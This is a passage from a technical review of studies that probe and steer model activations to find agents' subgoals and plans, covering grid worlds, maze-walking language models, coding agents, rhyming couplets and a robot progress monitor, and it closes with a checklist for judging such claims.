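This raises the log odds of the new subgoal over the old one by c. Moving a reading from 10 to 1 against the new subgoal to 10 to 1 in favour requires c = 2 ln 10, or about 4.6. If the probe was trained on rescaled activations, the experimenter must first divide each weight by the standard deviation of the activation entry it multiplies. The experimenter should try several values of c at every layer, and then change several layers together, since a change to one layer may fade.

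Pushing the activations along random directions shows how much effect any disturbance of the same size would have. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a second control, the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels, and applies both controls at the same layer, step and strength as the real direction. The control pushes must be the same length as the real one. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of empathy in language models, the size of a push depends on how much the activations vary along its direction, so the empathy directions get a larger push than a random one. The Sokoban results are a good reason to use many random directions and report the range of their effects.

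The test should measure behaviour over many steps. A single move upwards is weak evidence, because it may bring the agent closer to several colours at once. A better criterion is whether the agent reaches both colours of the commanded subgoal, in order and before any other colour. Testing this over many layouts prevents a direction that only means "go up" from passing.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues applied most of this procedure to language models writing stories. They trained probes to predict whether the next event would change a relationship between characters, then pushed the model's activations along the probe's direction at every token. They measured the share of such events in the whole story and compared it with the share in stories written with no push and with equally large pushes in a random direction. In OLMo-3.1-32B, strong pushes in either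 direction changed the share as intended, with some loss of quality. In a smaller pilot with Gemma-4-31B, the same method gave no comparable control, although upcoming events were at least as easy to decode.

A failure like the one in Gemma doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the representation may need more than one direction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of written reasoning in language models, found that pushing along a single probe direction had no more effect than pushing along a random one. Combining eight directions changed the behaviour in 14 of 57 cases (25%) of one type, compared with at most 5% for any single direction.

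Another useful test is to delete information instead of adding it. *Detection != Reliable Control* removes a probe's direction from every layer and every token, so that later layers cannot restore it, and compares the result with removing random directions. In the grid world, the experimenter could remove the three dimensions that the probe reads and measure how much worse the model predicts the next action. If the model uses those dimensions to represent the subgoal, its predictions should get worse at junctions where the possible subgoals require different moves, and change much less in corridors.

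## Probing for goals and plans in language models and agents

In the grid world of Kobayashi and colleagues, the experimenters know the true subgoal at every step, and the base model never sees the task list. A language model agent lacks both advantages, because nobody can be sure which subgoal it has at a given moment and its prompt often states the overall goal.

No published study seems to have extended the grid-world result to large language models. Such a study would train a probe on a language model to recover an agent's current subgoal while the model reads a record of that agent's behaviour. The closest work is *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), in which language models infer an agent's goal from its actions and answer in words. In one example, the agent is stacking lettered blocks and has taken only one action. The model gives every candidate goal the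 same likelihood, because one action is too little evidence to tell them apart. Because the model was asked about goals, its answer doesn't show whether a model also estimates goals when it is only predicting what the agent will do next.

Most experiments that probe language models look for the model's own plans, such as its next moves in a maze, the code it is about to write, or the word that will end a line of poetry.

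### Labels, prompts and token positions

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, walk through grids drawn in text. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so fetching the key was clearly a subgoal. Another version had no door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves brought it closer to the key. If an experimenter labels each step with the subgoal of an ideal route, no step in this version is labelled "key", so a probe trained on these labels could not detect an attraction to the key even if the activations contained one. Labelling steps by the model's behaviour could instead mark a subgoal where there was none, because the model may have stepped on the key by accident.

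A probe can also succeed because the prompt states the answer. In a follow-up study, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) told the same model at every step whether it was holding the key. A linear probe at the end of the prompt then recovered this fact with 100% accuracy. The probe may have found only a copy of the statement in the prompt, and a probe for a goal that the prompt names could succeed in the same way. It is more informative to probe for something the prompt leaves open, such as which of two equally short routes the model will take.

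Studies also differ in which tokens they probe. The grid-world base model takes one action per time step, but GPT-OSS-20B wrote a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning before each move in the follow-up study. Arghal and colleagues read their maps from three markers that the chat format inserts before and after the reasoning. These tokens are the same every time, so differences between their activations must come from the context. Okcu and colleagues used the last three tokens of the prompt and the last three of the reasoning. The reasoning can end in many different ways, which adds variation unrelated to what the probe is meant to detect. Part of any drop in probe accuracy after reasoning could therefore come from the choice of tokens.

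Okcu and colleagues also measured when the model settles on a move. They interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced it to choose a move immediately. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through, with 524 tokens left. A probe at the end of the prompt is therefore usually too early to detect a settled choice, and a probe at the end of the reasoning may detect one that was settled hundreds of tokens earlier.

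### A map of the grid

To find out what the model's activations encode about its surroundings, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the whole grid. Given an activation vector and the coordinates of one cell, a probe classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding. A nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

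However, their linear probe could hardly have read a map in any format. It computed a score for each label c as follows:

score(c) = w_c · h + a_c x + b_c y + constant

Here h is the activation vector, x and y are the cell's coordinates, and the other symbols are trained weights. Because the activations and the coordinates are in separate terms, a change in the activations shifts the log odds of "goal" over "open floor" by the same amount in every cell. It can't raise the odds in one corner and lower them in another, as it would have to for the probe to read the goal's location. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each cell, as researchers did for the squares of an Othello board. Until someone runs that test, the gap between 70% and 39% is weak evidence about whether the map is linear.

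The nonlinear probe found between 83% and 99% of the goals, depending on grid size, but its maps were blurred because it also labelled neighbouring cells as goals. When the researchers kept only the most likely cell, it was on average less than two moves from the true position, even on 15 by 15 grids. The maps' accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards. The researchers probed the same markers both times, so the choice of tokens is less likely to explain this drop.

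The researchers then used the maps to examine the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. The researchers interpret these moves as sensible actions based on an inaccurate map. But some matches are bound to be luck, because two of the four possible moves often shorten the path on an open grid. Many wrong moves would therefore be right even on a map with random errors. Moving the decoded goal by the same distance in random directions would show how many matches to expect by chance.

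### The next move and the moves after it

Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the next ten moves. Their decoder is a small transformer, not a linear probe, and it reads the activations of three tokens. It predicts all ten moves at once, so it can't base its predictions of later moves on its predictions of earlier ones. They trained it on 3,000 runs and tested it on 300.

The best decoder predicted the first move correctly in 41.5% of runs using activations from before reasoning and in 66.5% using activations from after it. The activations from after reasoning also gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves. For longer sequences, the activations from before reasoning did better, and the decoder using them predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs and all of the first seven in 3.8%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations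 from the overall route towards the next move.

The evidence is strong for the next move but weak for longer plans. An accuracy of 7.3% is about 22 of the 300 runs. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but this baseline is too low because routes often repeat the same move several times in a row. Always guessing the most common five-move sequence would be a better baseline.

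Even when the decoder produces a correct sequence of moves, the model may not have planned it. The model chooses one move at a time, and the decoder could have computed a likely route from the positions of the agent and the goal. Arghal and colleagues argue against this explanation because a four-layer decoder did no better overall than a two-layer one. But the larger decoder may have overfitted, since it was trained on only 3,000 runs.

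As a preliminary test of whether the model uses this information, they replaced its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The choice of move changed only when they replaced all layers at once, either at the tokens that draw the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing a single layer at the chat markers, where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The markers may hold only a copy of the map, since the model still has access to the original grid in its prompt.

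### The gap between belief and action

Okcu and colleagues analysed 3,194 decisions by the same model in a single 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They tested their probes on combinations of position, key and door that were absent from the probes' training data. The nonlinear probe for the agent's location was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, compared with 2.6% for guessing among the 39 cells. Its predictions were within one cell of the true location 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after it.

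The study then asks whether the model's moves fit its decoded belief about where it is:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move the model made

Both expectations average over the locations to which the probe assigns some probability. The value of each state comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers preferences from choices. The researchers fitted a linear function of the activations so that the model's moves would tend to lead to high-value states. With reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 over all decisions and from 0.316 to 0.199 on combinations new to the probes. The second pair is more trustworthy because the first includes decisions used to train the probes.

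Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. A weak point in this argument is their value function, which predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four, and 45.2% after it. If the value function describes the model's preferences badly, the model's moves will look inconsistent with its beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. Some of the drop in the gap between beliefs and actions may therefore come from the value function fitting better after reasoning.

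More direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the model moved into a wall. When the researchers separately asked it about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases are only an illustration, and the question may have prompted the model to compute that the way was blocked when it had not done so before moving.

The researchers also tried to change the model's decisions. When they added a sentence to its reasoning saying that its second choice was correct, the model switched every time if its confidence in the eventual move was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if its confidence was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Editing the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning was much less effective. A steering direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often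 as a random direction of the same length. Replacing these tokens' entire activations with those from another decision worked 20.8% of the time at the best layer.

This contrast between reading and steering is weaker than it seems. At these tokens, the researchers had decoded how decisive the model was well, but not which move it preferred. Their readout of decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true value, compared with 0.64 for a baseline given the length of the reasoning. The failed edits targeted the choice of move and left the earlier reasoning intact, so the model could still retrieve its original choice from there. Okcu and colleagues note that the failed edits don't show that the model ignores the information.

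### Predicting the results of later code edits

Coding agents work on longer tasks than these mazes. For *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 attempts by two open-weight models at 1,231 software tasks. The agents read files, edited code and ran tests, typically for about 50 steps. The researchers saved the residual stream at every fifth generated token and trained linear probes to predict properties of the code, such as whether it would pass all the tests. They updated each label only when the agent edited the code.

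They measured the probes' performance by AUC, another name for AUROC. Probes for passing all tests reached 0.83 at the best layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 at the best layer of Laguna-XS.2. Accuracy was lowest at the first layer, peaked in the middle layers and fell slightly at the last, much as in the studies of depth described earlier. The researchers kept all attempts at a task in the same data split, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. Probes for the test results also worked on a second set of tasks without retraining, although less well.

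Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the state of the code up to 50 steps later. For Laguna-XS.2, the AUC for predicting whether the code passes all tests started at 0.77 on one set of tasks and 0.82 on the other. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60. Silva and colleagues interpret this as a "latent programming horizon", meaning that the activations encode edits the agent has yet to make.

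### A plan or the difficulty of the task?

Several simpler explanations could account for the same curve. The median attempt contained only two edits, so the code often stays the same over 25 steps. A probe that reads only the current state of the code would then also predict its future state, with accuracy that falls as more edits intervene. The label also depends on progress. One property, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, can't be true before the first edit, so a probe could beat chance on it just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet.

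Task difficulty is another possible explanation for the probe's accuracy, since easy tasks more often end in working code. Silva and colleagues cite *No Answer Needed* (2025), in which Cencerrado and colleagues used a language model's activations on the question alone to predict whether it would answer correctly. Such a signal would not fade much with distance, so it could explain why the AUC stays above 0.5 at 50 steps ahead. Splitting the data by task doesn't remove this signal, because a probe can learn what easy tasks have in common and recognise new ones. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule it out either, because that breaks the labels' link with difficulty as well as with plans.

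The study therefore shows that the activations carry information about how the work is going and will go, but not that they contain a plan. Its data include up to ten attempts at each task, which would allow a stricter test. An experimenter could take attempts at the same task that are at the same step and currently fail the tests, and apply the probe before the next edit. If the probe ranked the attempts whose next edit succeeds above the others, difficulty, elapsed time and the current state of the code could not explain the ranking.

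Even then, the probe might only be detecting that the agent has understood the bug. A probe that predicted which of several plausible functions the agent would edit next would come closer to detecting a plan.

Silva and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations along a probe's direction changes the edits, and they leave this to future work.

### Words the model has not yet written

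Research on this question in ordinary text goes back to at least 2023, when Pal, Sun and colleagues reported in *Future Lens* that a single hidden state carries information about several future tokens. How far ahead this information extends depends heavily on the text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on three language models as they continued passages from a large collection of general text. Probe accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

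The probes on general text were the negative control for an experiment on rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ends in "fright", a model might end the second line with "night". The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than the general-text probes had predicted tokens at that distance. They also did better than probes on the first words of the second line, by a margin that grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest.

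The control shows that the probes can't predict distant tokens in just any text, but it doesn't show that a model has chosen its rhyme. The prompt contains "fright", which rules out most endings. A probe that detected "fright" at the line break could predict a common rhyme for it before the model had chosen one.

Ma and Rui therefore replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made the second line end in the other rhyme up to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which continued to rely on the last word of the first line, even though probes could read the rhyme at the line break in those models too. The intervention thus revealed a difference between the models that the probes had not. Even in Gemma, the activations at the line break may encode only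 the sound of the rhyme and not a particular word.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a stricter definition of planning. They count a model as planning only if a feature in its activations represents a word that comes later, and suppressing that feature changes the next token, changes at least one token leading up to that word, and removes the word from the output. In Gemma-2-2B, no feature met these conditions for a couplet that the model ended with "habit", so the model seems to have chosen the rhyme only when it reached that word.

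On programming problems, the same model planned only some of the time. In code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma because it was going to need the index "1" a few tokens later. Suppressing the feature for "1" made it close the bracket instead. Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" if the future word already appears in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to it. Under that rule, many claims about agents whose prompts name their goals would also be undecided.

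A probe's failure to predict later output is just as hard to interpret. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) used nonlinear probes to predict the later output of a model trained on an artificial grammar. The probes clearly beat random guessing only for the immediate next token, and the researchers call the results inconclusive. The probes received the activations from every layer and every earlier position, which could amount to about 590,000 numbers per example. With so many inputs, a probe can overfit and miss information that is there. The researchers argue that the nonlinear results set an upper limit on what a linear probe could find, but this is true only if training finds the best nonlinear probe.

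One method is to compress the activations into a small set of codes and measure the mutual information between the code for the prompt and the codes for later tokens. With an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When models had to find a path through a random network of nodes, it stayed high for later steps. On short paths, it was even higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, as if the model were working backwards from the goal. Failing to find long plans in one task is therefore weak evidence that models don't form them in other tasks.

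The path-finding problems also had a second correct path that the model did not take. On the shorter problems, the activations contained at least six times as much information about this path as about one that led nowhere. A probe trained only on the path taken would treat the alternative as an error, even though it may be part of the model's representation of which paths work.

### Monitoring a robot's progress

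Sometimes a probe can be useful even if nobody knows whether the model uses what it reads. In *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe estimates what fraction of a task remains from the activations of π0.5, the robot-control model described earlier. The probe trains only on successful runs, where the correct fraction at step t of a run with T steps is 1 − t/T, so nobody has to label anything by hand. While the robot works, the monitor computes this score:

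score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful run)

A high score means the robot is behind schedule. The monitor distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots.

The probe estimates progress rather than a subgoal, and elapsed time t may explain part of the monitor's performance. Even if the probe's estimate never changed, the score would rise with t, and any run that lasted much longer than average would trigger an alarm. Comparing the monitor with a simple time limit would show how much the activations add. For a warning system, that comparison matters more than whether the robot's actions depend on the direction the probe reads.

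### A checklist for claims about an agent's goal

These questions can help a reader judge a claim that a probe has found an agent's goal:

1. Whose goal is it: that of an agent in the data, the model's own in this task, or one that lasts across tasks?
2. Could the probe have given an unexpected answer? If every label comes from the ideal route, the probe can't report that the agent is after a useless key.
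3. Does the prompt contain the answer? If so, the probe may be reading a copy. Look for a target that the prompt leaves open, and check that the reading follows the goal when someone changes it.
4. How well would a simple rule do? The rule might use the step number, the current state, the difficulty of the task or the most common next moves.
5. Could this type of probe read the information at all, and could it work out the answer by itself? A linear probe may fail because of how it receives its inputs, and a large nonlinear one needs a check such as selectivity.
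6. Are the test cases new in the right way? Holding out whole tasks prevents the probe from recognising them, but separating plans from difficulty also requires comparing attempts at the same task.
7. Did anyone use the test data to choose the layer or the token position? Readings at neighbouring positions show whether the information is specific to one place.
8. Does the reading change at the right time? After a switch of goals, the probe should lag little more than an ideal observer of the kind that Jerpelea computed for a planted hidden state.
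9. Does changing the activations move the agent's behaviour towards the new goal, over several steps and by more than random changes of the same size? If nobody has tested this, the goal is only known to be readable.
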